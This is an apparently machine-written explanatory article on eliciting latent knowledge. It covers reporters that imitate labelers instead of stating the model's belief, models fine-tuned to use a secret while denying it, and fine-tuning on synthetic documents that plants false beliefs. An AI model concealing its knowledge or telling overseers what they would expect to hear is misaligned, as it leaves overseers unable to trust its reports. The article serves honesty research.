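# Engineering knowledge gaps between a model and its labelers for reporter-generalization experiments

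## Why testing a reporter requires a gap in knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things that the people who trained it cannot check. Developers teach a model to answer questions by showing it good answers or by rewarding highly rated ones. The training signal comes from a labeler, which can be a person, a smaller model or a fixed rule. A model that has learned to predict huge amounts of text or video may pick up facts that its labelers lack. It is then unclear whether their answers have taught the model to give its own best guess or to give the answer they would have given.

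Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation.

### The vault and the two reporters

The example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond and has many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them instead. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A second model learns how people would rate such footage, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would be rated highly.

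Some of those actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage still looks perfect, and the action sequence is too complicated for a person to follow. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, partly because the owner would then have to compete permanently with their own security system.

The predictor, though, has to carry information about the tampering internally to predict so well what the camera will show afterwards. That is roughly what "know" means in this literature. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition and rely instead on cases that hardly anyone would dispute, in which the question is about a plain fact (such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal), the model can use the words as people use them, and something inside the model tracks the fact and improves its predictions.

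A reporter is a component trained to answer questions about what the model knows. In the vault, it is an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation. In other experiments, it may be the model itself after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), or a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is easy to see, and people label what happened. They then hope the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI takes over.

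Two quite different reporters would pass that training. The direct translator gives the model's own best guess. Suppose the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator looks up where the diamond is and converts the position into the person's terms. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later post, puts the two side by side for a pair of worlds with identical footage:

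| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" | Direct translator: same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacked the camera and took the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | No |

A direct translator cannot do better than a perfect human simulator on any set of questions if both are scored against the labeler's answers. Let h(q) be the labeler's answer to a question q, and let m(q) be the model's best guess. Training penalizes a reporter whenever its answer differs from h(q). A perfect human simulator always returns h(q), so it is never penalized. A direct translator returns m(q), so it is penalized wherever m(q) differs from h(q). If the two never differ on the training questions, the reporters tie. If the labeler makes mistakes on those questions that the model would have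 avoided, the human simulator scores better.

The acceptable error rate depends on how quickly the honest reporter can be learned. According to Christiano and colleagues, if 10,000 examples are enough to train it, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 does little harm.

With clean labels, the outcome depends on inductive bias, which determines which of several equally good solutions gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors) settles on. Without experiments, there are plausible arguments for either outcome. The direct translator looks simpler because the predictor has already worked out what happened and the reporter need only look it up, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the larger and stranger the predictor's picture of the world, the more complex the direct translator has to be, while the model of the human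 stays the same size. In an earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano also worried that an AI whose task already involves predicting people can reuse that machinery to answer as they would. Language models, which learn by predicting human writing, look like a very clear case.

In early 2022, ARC ran a prize contest for training methods that would reliably produce the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes for ideas that beat every counterexample it had published so far, then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable failure was enough to rule out a proposal. The counterexamples therefore don't establish what an actual network would do when trained in an ordinary way, which has to be tested by experiment.

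The experiment needs questions on which the two reporters would answer differently. These are questions where the model's best guess is better than the labeler's, and a set of them is called a knowledge gap. Without a knowledge gap, even careful work on honesty can't determine which reporter a model has learned. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) examined whether language models can judge which of their own answers are correct. It found some encouraging generalization but acknowledges that its analysis could not separate "the truth" from "what humans say". The models had learned from human text, and the two coincide on most of what the models knew.

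### Christiano's proposed experiment

If the labelers do not know the correct answers, and no better judge is available, nobody can mark the reporter's answers to tell whether it is a direct translator or a fluent human simulator. A few months before the ELK report, Christiano (2021) proposed a way around this problem in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Experimenters can act as if people were ignorant of something that they in fact know.

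In his translation example, a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is trained to predict sentences in both English and French but without a large collection of translations. The aim is to have it answer questions in English about French sentences. Some questions are about grammar (why would a certain phrase be an error?), some about the meaning of a word, and some about tone (does the speaker sound angry or sad?). The supervisors have a French dictionary and a grammar book but cannot read French. They can check answers about grammar and word meaning, but they can only guess at tone from the literal meanings.

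In the experiment, the model is fine-tuned to answer questions about grammar and definitions well, then asked about tone. It already has some information about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word of a French sentence. The experiment tests whether its answers give the supervisors that information. Nobody could check this in the real situation, but here bilingual judges can grade the answers about tone at test time. During training, they supply answers only about grammar and definitions.

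Christiano drew this as a grid, an idea he traced to a talk by the researcher John Schulman. Schulman had suggested that generalization may be easier when it means filling in a missing cell. A tick means that training has selected for the behaviour, and the question mark is the cell that training never covers.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses to make predictions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
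| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

The top row distinguishes this design from an ordinary test of generalization, where a model that does badly on a new kind of question may just lack the ability. Here the model already uses the knowledge for something else, so a failure is more informative about the machinery for reporting than about the knowledge. For scoring, Christiano preferred to fix one category and compare a model that had supervision in it with one that did not, rather than compare tone with grammar, since one may be harder than the other. He doubted that grammar, definitions and tone were the best split. The columns could instead be languages, with training on German and Spanish and testing on French, or reading levels, with training on sentences up to an eighth-grade level and testing on college prose.

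The middle row was an addition, and it is the most disputed part of the design. Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone would not carry over to tone. One reason is that the model may not know what kind of answer a question about tone calls for. Asked whether an author is angry or sad, it might answer that "en colère" means "angry". A supervisor who doesn't know French can see that this is the wrong kind of answer. If the model says instead that the word "fin" suggests sadness, the supervisor can see that this is the right kind without knowing whether it is true. So he would reward accurate answers about grammar and definitions, and plausible answers about tone. Supervisors could also check the claimed tone against the literal meaning, or ask about one construction in several contexts and compare the answers. Answers that pass these checks are either true or very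 convincing bluffs. Since the model must already tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about tone too might be the easiest thing to learn.

One commenter on the proposal put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The commenter argued that researchers had already seen that rewarding plausibility produces outputs that are plausible but often wrong, and that such training might hide the problem without fixing it. Christiano answered that each added check rules out more of the bad ways to respond, until few policies besides the honest one remain. The commenter doubted that so few would remain, because a completely honest policy passes the checks, but so might a coherent policy that is often mistaken, as might policies at every level of accuracy in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent under many checks requires a real understanding of what people mean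 by the words, and that no one had seriously tried this approach.

Neither side had data, but plausibility training does change what a result would mean. It rewards the model for satisfying someone who cannot check its answers to the held-out questions, which is what a human simulator is good at. If a reporter was still accurate on tone after this training, that would be stronger evidence of honesty than the same accuracy without it, but an inaccurate reporter would be harder to interpret.

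A different commenter pointed out that every cell, ticked or not, is a matter of degree. GPT-3 only partly understood tone, and fine-tuning it on correct answers about tone would both draw out what it knew and teach it more. Suppose a model with that supervision gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and a model trained only for coherence does so 17% of the time. The difference could reflect dishonesty or ignorance. Christiano said he would tentatively call this a negative result and would want to see how the gap changes as models grow.

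Christiano wanted only three to five categories of question because he thought the real problem has about that many. People answer some questions quickly, some with careful thought, and some correctly only through a very thorough analysis that catches the errors careful people make. The remaining questions are ones people never get right. Reaching them means generalizing to a new regime with only a handful of earlier jumps to learn from. A thousand kinds of question would give the method a much better chance, since machine learning generalizes best from many varied examples, but success with so many similar categories would be little evidence that the method could make this last jump.

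He put the chance of a strong positive result in the translation setting at "maybe ~50%". (The ELK report includes a separate 50% estimate of his, that the worst-case version of the problem has a solution at all.) He also expected the experiments to run into ordinary generalization failures well before anything like the human simulator. He then called the simulator the "instrumental policy", a model that answers well only because good answers score well, as opposed to the "intended policy" of honest reporting. He did not expect the instrumental policy to appear in systems like GPT-3.

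A low score on tone would not by itself have shown that the model was imitating its supervisors, because the model might have been confused or have had no practice in talking about tone. Its wrong answers would show imitation only if they matched the ones its supervisors would give. For example, if a French sentence has only polite words but a contemptuous tone, a reporter that calls it friendly is giving the same wrong answer as a supervisor who relies on a dictionary.

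The forecast about GPT-3 does not carry over to much stronger models. By 2025, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues had assembled a suite of settings in which models make statements they believe to be false, and used it to compare ways of making models honest (*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*). *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the older terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" to frame its method.

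### Model, labeler, experimenter

Christiano's design works because it separates the roles of model, labeler and experimenter. The model has information about tone that the labeler, who supplies the training answers, lacks or pretends to lack. The experimenter designs the test and has an answer key that the labeler lacks, here from the bilingual judges. If the labeler knows everything the model could report, both kinds of reporter give the same answers. If the experimenter knows no more than the labeler, nobody can grade the reporter's answers. And if the model has no more information than the labeler, a wrong answer shows only that the model lacked the information.

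The ELK report describes a version of the same separation, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage. The labels therefore contain facts the watchers missed, and a reporter that simulates a watcher gets those labels wrong. But a reporter could learn to draw the best conclusions that any human could draw from the footage. It would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, and would still miss a theft that relied on physics no human understands. Experiments with a human answer key have the same weakness, since a reporter that passes may be simulating a better-informed human.

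Researchers can give the three parties different knowledge in several ways. They can fine-tune a model on made-up or private facts that the labeler never sees. They can train it on a simulated world whose full state the computer records, and show the labeler only part of that state. They can generate the training labels with a rule that is wrong in a known way, and keep the correct answers for the test. They can take labels from a smaller model or from people without the relevant expertise, and get the correct answers from experts or an existing answer key. Or they can work in a narrow domain where models already outperform people, such as Go, which Christiano suggested, and look for a way to check answers that doesn't depend on human judgment.

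## What a usable gap must contain and how results are scored

Each test question x has four answers: the truth t(x), the model's best guess m(x), the labeler's answer l(x) (written h(q) in the account of the vault), and the reporter's answer r(x). A direct translator gives r(x) = m(x) on every question, while a human simulator gives r(x) = l(x). The experimenter can look up t, l and r but has to infer m, and many scoring mistakes come from inferring m badly or not at all.

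A gap is usable if it meets four conditions:

- The model knows. On the questions in the gap, m(x) equals t(x) clearly more often than l(x) does.
- The labeler's errors are regular enough for the model to learn to predict them.
- The experimenter holds t(x) for the test questions.
- No training label reveals t(x) for the questions in the gap.

The labeler's errors must be regular, because random errors create no gap. Suppose a labeler works out the correct answers to a set of yes/no questions and then flips 30% of them at random. Nobody can predict which ones, so the best prediction of each label is still the true answer. A reporter that has learned to predict labels therefore gives the same answers as one that has learned to tell the truth. From here on, l(x) means the labeler's predictable answer, and random slips count as noise. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*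 (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) uses wrong labels built from regular mistakes for this kind of reason. Its faulty labeler for addition accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high.

The truth can also leak into training without anyone adding it to the labels. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned large language models on labels from small ones. Their main score on language tasks was about 15 percentage points higher when they stopped training at peak accuracy against the truth than when they trained to the end. They described this as cheating, since a real developer would have no truth to check against. They had also consulted the truth many times while developing their methods, so they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. The truth can also leak into probes. Some methods find a direction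 in the activations without labels but don't determine which end means "true", so the experimenter uses a few labels to decide. That choice alone can give a probe with random weights a high score, so Mallen and colleagues included random probes as a baseline.

A model's original training data is harder to control. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that this data included, in some form, simple science questions like those in one of their tests. A model trained on people's correct answers to such questions has been trained to report the knowledge as well as to have it. It would not have had this training for facts that no one has ever written down.

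### Showing that the model knows

The experimenter can't establish m by asking the reporter, because the experiment tests whether the reporter is honest. One alternative is to check whether the model uses the fact in another task, as Christiano did with tone. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to write replies that fit a female user but to deny, when asked, that it knew the user's gender. The replies show that the model has the information even when it denies it. This evidence can be collected fact by fact, but each fact needs a second task that depends on it, and many facts have no such task.

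A version that takes less work compares the model's own answers across settings. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this with scenarios from the MASK benchmark. They asked the model a question in a neutral setting, took the answer as its belief, then applied pressure and checked whether the model contradicted that answer. This measures m separately from t, since a sincere mistake appears in both settings. For ELK, though, we can't assume that the neutral answer shows what the model knows, because it also comes from a trained question-answerer. If that question-answerer is already a human simulator, the two answers will agree and both may differ from what the model knows.

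Another approach is to estimate a supervised ceiling by training a copy of the model on true answers and testing it on held-out questions. Burns and colleagues say that the copy's score should correspond, intuitively, to "everything the strong model knows". A commenter's objection to Christiano applies here too: training on correct answers teaches the model new things as well as drawing out what it already knows. How much this matters depends on the material. Learning who published one record tells a model little about who published another, so a high score on held-out record labels is good evidence of prior knowledge. A high score on held-out chess puzzles is weaker evidence, because the copy may have become better at chess during training.

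The ceiling also depends on how the experimenter builds it. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues got 82% average accuracy by fine-tuning on true labels and 72% from a linear probe trained on the same labels. When they fine-tuned the model on the weak labels before training the probe on true labels, the probe reached 78%, because fine-tuning had changed what a probe could extract. An experimenter who wants to know what the model knew before it became a reporter should therefore measure m before that training.

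Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer the most explicit definition. They take a question, a set of plausible answers and some way of scoring each answer with information from the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

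K equals 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. K depends on the scoring method, so it can be used to compare what a model expresses with what it stores. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is right. Internal methods can use the model's activations. If an internal method gives a higher average K than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

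Gekhman and colleagues tested this by sampling 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Their internal method, a linear probe, found more knowledge than any external method in all three of their main models. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

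An example in *Inside-Out* shows that a model's best guess can depend on how it is measured. Asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, the Gemma model gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Ranking the candidate answers by that probability gives K = 3/8, and ranking them by the "True" method gives 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, so K = 1. A labeler might also say "BMW". If the experimenter takes m from the model's output, the model and the labeler then agree, and the question can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of reporter. If the experimenter takes m from the probe, they disagree, and a reporter that answers "BMW" has given the labeler's answer instead of the model's.

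The probe has weaknesses too. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, so that it would not learn the test facts itself. But a probe trained on labeled answers is already a reporter in the sense used here. If the reporter under test is also a probe, the two may agree only because similar training produced similar errors, so evidence from another task is stronger.

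### Decisive items and the two shares

A decisive item is a test question on which m(x) ≠ l(x), so the two kinds of reporter answer it differently. Two numbers summarize what happens on the decisive items:

translator share = P(r = m | m ≠ l)

simulator share = P(r = l | m ≠ l)

A perfect direct translator has a translator share of 1, and a perfect human simulator has a simulator share of 1. If a question has only two possible answers, the reporter's answer on every decisive item matches either the model's or the labeler's, so the two shares add up to 1. A reporter that flips a coin then gets 0.5 on each share, and so does one that reports its knowledge on half of the items and copies the labeler on the other half.

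Adding a third possible answer helps distinguish random errors from copying the labeler. Suppose a reporter gives the model's best guess 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random between the other two answers. Its translator share is 80%, its simulator share is 10%, and the remaining 10% of its answers match neither party. A reporter that copies the labeler on a fifth of the decisive items and gives the model's best guess on the rest never gives the third answer. More generally, with k possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, noise alone produces a simulator share equal to the "neither" share divided by k − 2. Only a simulator share above that level suggests copying. Even then, the evidence is not conclusive, because labelers' mistakes are often tempting enough that a confused reporter could make them independently, and a reporter may also be tracking some third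 feature.

### Two reporters with the same accuracy

Much of the literature scores reporters by accuracy, or by a measure derived from it. Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered (PGR), the fraction of the distance between the labeler and the ceiling that the reporter covers:

PGR = (reporter's accuracy − labeler's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − labeler's accuracy)

PGR is 0 for a reporter that does no better than its labeler and 1 for one that reaches the ceiling. It doesn't show how the reporter got there, as an invented example makes clear. Take a set of yes/no questions on which the model is right 90% of the time and the labeler 70%, and suppose that their errors are independent of each other. (The labeler's errors are still regular. They just have nothing to do with the model's.)

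| Model | Labeler | Share of questions | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% | No |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% | No |

The decisive items make up 27% + 7% = 34% of the questions.

Suppose one reporter follows the model on half of the decisive items and the labeler on the other half, chosen without regard to which is right. It is correct on the 63% of items where both are right and on half of the 34% where exactly one is, so its accuracy is 63% + 17% = 80%. Another reporter is a direct translator whose answers flip at random 12.5% of the time. It is correct when the model is right and the answer doesn't flip, or when the model is wrong and the answer flips, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80%. Both have a PGR of (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 50%.

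| Reporter | Accuracy | PGR | Translator share | Contradicts both parties when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect direct translator | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect human simulator | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half and half | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Translator with 12.5% flips | 80% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Coin flip | 50% | −100% | 50% | 50% |

A developer would want to treat the two 80% reporters differently. Asking the noisy translator the same question several times and taking the majority answer would remove most of its errors, if the flips are independent. The half-and-half reporter would repeat the labeler's mistakes no matter how often the developer asked.

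The last column shows that non-decisive questions are still useful. When the model and the labeler agree, a reporter that mixes the two should give their shared answer, so contradictions measure noise even if only two answers are possible. This noise estimate applies to decisive questions only if the reporter is equally noisy on both kinds, and decisive questions may well be harder.

Overall agreement with the labeler gives another hint. A reporter that always told the truth would agree with the labeler exactly as often as the labeler is right, here 70% of the time. The half-and-half reporter agrees 83% of the time and the noisy translator 62%. Burns and colleagues found that their plainly fine-tuned models' agreement with their labelers was often noticeably higher than the labelers' accuracy, and concluded that the models were copying some of the labelers' errors.

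PGR also becomes unstable when the labeler is nearly as good as the ceiling, because the denominator is close to zero. Mallen and colleagues used a version based on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. On their questions about capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and every probing method had a negative PGR, from −0.93 down to −8.43. On a dataset about authors, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and PGR ranged from −23.80 to 5.38.

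The shares have no such denominator, but they need enough decisive items. In the example, 1,000 questions would yield about 340 decisive items, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points if the true share is 50%.

### Why the truth can't stand in for the best guess

Scoring answers against t, which is on file, instead of m, which is hard to observe, can count honest answers as dishonest. In the worked example, the labeler gets 30% of the questions wrong. On those questions, a perfect direct translator gives the true answer only 90% of the time. On the other 10% of them, the model has made the same mistake as the labeler, so an honest report of its belief looks like imitation.

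Scoring correctness on the decisive items is worse. The perfect translator is right on 27 of every 34, so it appears 79% honest. The perfect simulator is right on the other 7, so it appears 21% honest even though it never reports what the model thinks. With a weaker model, the difference between the two scores nearly disappears. If the model is right 75% of the time and the labeler is still right 70% of the time, 40% of the questions are decisive, and a perfect translator is correct on 56% of them, which an experimenter could easily mistake for chance.

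These numbers assume independent errors, but a model trained on human writing probably shares many human mistakes. In the extreme case, the 90% model is wrong only on questions that the labeler also gets wrong. Then only 20% of the questions are decisive, and the model is right on all of them, so using t there does no harm. But on all the questions the labeler gets wrong, the perfect translator gives the true answer only two-thirds of the time.

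Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish honest answers from true ones using the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee passes on one of their rare mistakes, his call is honest but not true. The same is true if he overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. The paper proves that honest and true answers coincide when the agent's observations are enough to settle the answer and the agent is capable enough to draw the right conclusion from them.

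That suggests keeping only the questions for which separate evidence shows m(x) = t(x), and then scoring against t. Mallen and colleagues come close to this. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and wrongly, by a rule, when it names Bob. They then scored probes only on examples where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, so that 1 means full alignment with the truth and 0 means full alignment with Bob. To check that the knowledge was still present when the model answered as Bob, they trained a probe on true labels in Bob's contexts. It reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts. Results from questions filtered this way apply to what the model knows firmly and may not extend to its less certain beliefs.

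On yes/no questions, errors in measuring m can make an honest reporter look partly dishonest, but they can't make a pure simulator look honest. Suppose the experimenter's reading of m is wrong on a random 10% of the questions in the worked example. About 37% of the questions now look decisive, but the model and the labeler actually agree on some of them. A perfect translator sides with the labeler on those, so its translator share drops to 82%. A perfect simulator still scores 0% because it sides with the labeler on every question.

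### What the 2026 theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues also ask which kind of reporter can result from training. They call the reporter the agent and the labeler the evaluator. They call the human simulator an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. They represent the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, the agent's decisions and its reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. It is robustly capable on a set of circumstances if its answers get the highest possible expected reward in all of them.

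Their Theorem 5.1 states that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. As in the vault example, imitating the evaluator then earns more reward than answering truthfully, and a robustly capable agent always takes the better option. In the worked example, a perfect simulator would earn the reward on every training question, and a perfect translator would earn it on 66% of them.

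Showing that the agent is dishonest and not just wrong takes more work. Friedl and colleagues use an earlier result by two members of their group, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an agent which does well enough under many changes to its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. The result holds for almost all causal diagrams of this kind, provided that the best policy changes with the circumstances and that the agent's answer affects only its reward. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This sets aside the problem, raised in the vault example, of translating a strange internal picture into human terms.

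The theorem is proved only for the circumstances used in training. An agent that copied the evaluator's mistakes there but reported its own beliefs on some new kind of question would earn the same reward in training, so the theorem does not establish how an agent would answer new kinds of question.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but does make some elsewhere. The paper's example is an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. The labels are all correct, but after training the agent is given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. An agent that reports whether the code is correct and one that reports what the engineer would say (the evaluation simulator) earn the same reward on every training example. Their answers differ only on code with the subtle flaws. If the training method is indifferent between robustly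 capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any of them, it may therefore produce the evaluation simulator.

### Labelers that err in training, and labelers that err only at test

The two theorems correspond to two kinds of experiment. In one, the training examples include decisive items, which the labeler gets wrong, so their labels reward imitation. Theorem 5.1 describes what perfect optimization would produce. Burns and colleagues expect plain fine-tuning on unlimited data to produce the same result, perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Real training stops far short of that, and their large models usually did better than their labelers. This kind of experiment measures how well a reporter avoids repeating the labeler's mistakes when the labels reward repeating them. The result depends on how long training runs, so a single score taken at the end can mislead.

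In the other kind, the labeler is wrong only at test time. Christiano's tone experiment is of this kind if the model is trained only on the answers about grammar and definitions. Inductive bias then determines the outcome, as it does in the vault example when the labels are clean.

This design makes the condition about learnable errors harder to meet. A reporter that has never seen the labeler go wrong can copy its mistakes only if it can infer them from something else. A language model trained on enough human writing can guess which bugs an engineer would miss, but it can't guess the errors of a labeler that follows an invented rule found nowhere in its training. An experiment with such a labeler would find no simulator even if the reporter would copy errors it could predict, so the result would not show whether the reporter tends to simulate the labeler. The experimenter therefore has to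 show that the model can predict l on the test questions, with the same care as for m. Similarly, Burns and colleagues worry that large models in their setup may lack ready-made features for predicting small models' mistakes, while future models will probably be very good at predicting people's.

Experimenters can also mix the two designs by adding a small proportion of wrong labels to a clean training set. Raising that proportion step by step shows how large it must be to turn a translator into a simulator.

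Neither theorem gives the frequency of honest reporters in practice. Theorem 5.1 is about agents that optimize perfectly, and trained networks do not. Theorem 5.2 rules out a guarantee of honesty, but its "may" is compatible with a simulator in one training run out of a million or in every run. The assumption of indifference leaves out inductive bias. Only many training runs, scored on decisive items, can show which reporter that bias favours. If twenty independent runs produced no simulators, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a simulator rate of about 14%.

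## Private facts put into a model by fine-tuning

The most direct way to give a model knowledge that its labelers lack is to invent a fact and train the model on it. The experimenter has an answer key from the start, and the model can't have learned from human text to report the fact.

A full experiment of this kind has five steps:

1. Invent a set of facts.
2. Fine-tune a model on documents or dialogues that state the facts or depend on them.
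3. Check, with a separate task, that the model uses them.
4. Train a reporter on the implanted facts that the labelers know.
5. Test the reporter on the implanted facts that they don't know.

Suppose the facts are about a fictional shipping company, and the labelers get a briefing on half of its ships. They supply the reporter's training answers for those ships. The experimenter then asks the reporter about the other ships and checks its answers against the original list of facts.

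The labelers have never heard of those other ships, so they have no answer for a human simulator to copy, except perhaps "I don't know". One remedy is to give them an out-of-date briefing that covers every ship, and to include the same briefing in the model's training documents so that the model can predict their mistakes. Another is to implant a false claim about the real world. If the model learns from its training documents that cakes bake at 450°F, a labeler who hasn't seen them will still say 350°F, and the model can predict this from the rest of its training data. A direct translator would then answer 450°F, while a human simulator would answer 350°F.

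When the implanted claims are false, the answer key still counts them as true, so the test works only if the model's best guess has changed to 450°F. If the model still treats 350°F as correct and is only imitating the documents, the scores are reversed, because the honest reporter is the one that answers 350°F.

Fine-tuning on question-and-answer dialogues that state the private fact would already train the model to report it. Documents are safer, as are dialogues in which a good reply depends on the fact but never mentions it.

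None of the experiments described here includes all five steps, but they do show how well implanting works and how hard it is to get an implanted fact back out.

### Models that use a secret and deny it

For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, researchers trained three families of models that use a secret in their replies but conceal it when asked. One is the family that denies knowing the user's gender.

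| Family | Secret | How the model learned to use it | What the auditor had to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A single word, such as "gold" | 300 conversations in which the model gives hints and a user guesses | The word, in one guess |
| Secret Side Constraint | An instruction in the prompt, in an encoding called Base64 | 43,000 examples of obeying such instructions ("reply in Polish", "use only upper case") | The instruction, in five guesses |
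| User Gender | Whether the user is male or female | 500 first-person questions with replies that suit one gender | Male or female |

The secret word never appears in the Taboo training data, and no training example states the user's gender. The models have to infer both from what the good replies have in common. To train concealment, the researchers added examples in which someone tries to extract the secret and the model does not reveal it.

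They also diluted the small Taboo and User Gender datasets with ten times as much unrelated chat. They had skipped this step in an earlier draft, and the Taboo model's activations became so skewed towards its secret that methods for reading them worked unrealistically well. Narrow training alone can therefore make an implanted fact much easier to find than an ordinary one.

Each family of models was given a task that depends on its secret, to check that the models used it. The Taboo models gave hints about a word of their choice, the Side Constraint model received new encoded instructions, and the gender models answered questions with two possible answers, where the right one depends on the user's gender. The models scored about as well as the original models did with the secret written in their prompts.

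The auditor was a smaller language model than the one under test. The researchers told it what sort of secret to look for and gave it a single exchange with the tested model, together with the output of one elicitation technique. They compared how often it guessed correctly with how often it did so when given only the exchange. For the encoded instructions, a judge model rated how close each of the auditor's five guesses came, and only the best rating counted.

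On prompts that asked for the secret directly, black-box techniques, which use only the model's input and output text, worked best. Supplying the opening words of a message and letting the model continue brought the success rate above 90% for the encoded instructions and for gender, where random guessing would get 50%. White-box techniques, which read the model's activations, helped less, and almost nothing worked on Taboo. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, which had no secret. These readings didn't help the auditor, except for a small gain on the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

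These experiments test whether a secret can be extracted from a model that has learned to hide it. Such a model need not be a human simulator, but in the gender setting the two would give much the same answer to a direct question. A labeler who had read only the conversation would say that they can't tell the user's gender, and a model with a rule to deny knowing it says the same.

Several of the results look more like the model following a rule than working out a labeler's beliefs. The researchers explain the weaker white-box results on direct questions by noting that the model can refuse without consulting its secret, so the secret often isn't there to be read. They did notably better on Taboo when they asked for the word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English word. A model that was working out a labeler's beliefs would have no reason to change its answer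 with the language. One technique that worked very well was having the model write the user's next message, where a habit learned for the assistant's replies need not apply.

Revealing the private fact to the labeler could distinguish a human simulator from a model with a fixed rule of denial. If the user mentions that she is pregnant, a labeler reading the conversation knows her gender, so a human simulator should report it, while a model with a fixed rule would keep denying.

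### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

The cake example comes from research on synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on machine-written documents that present a claim as true. Rowan Wang and others described the procedure in 2025. Later that year, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues) tested how deeply models hold the resulting beliefs.

To put a claim into a model, researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background that explains away obvious contradictions. A language model then plans and writes research papers, news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 of these documents, each preceded by a short marker, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model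 tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

Researchers used fine-tuning to implant 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, they also tried mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights directly, and putting the fact in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

The tests of generality give the model a task in which the fact matters but the question doesn't mention it. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing code to run a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. Models given the false fact through SDF or in their prompt used it in most of these tasks, while mechanistic editing did poorly.

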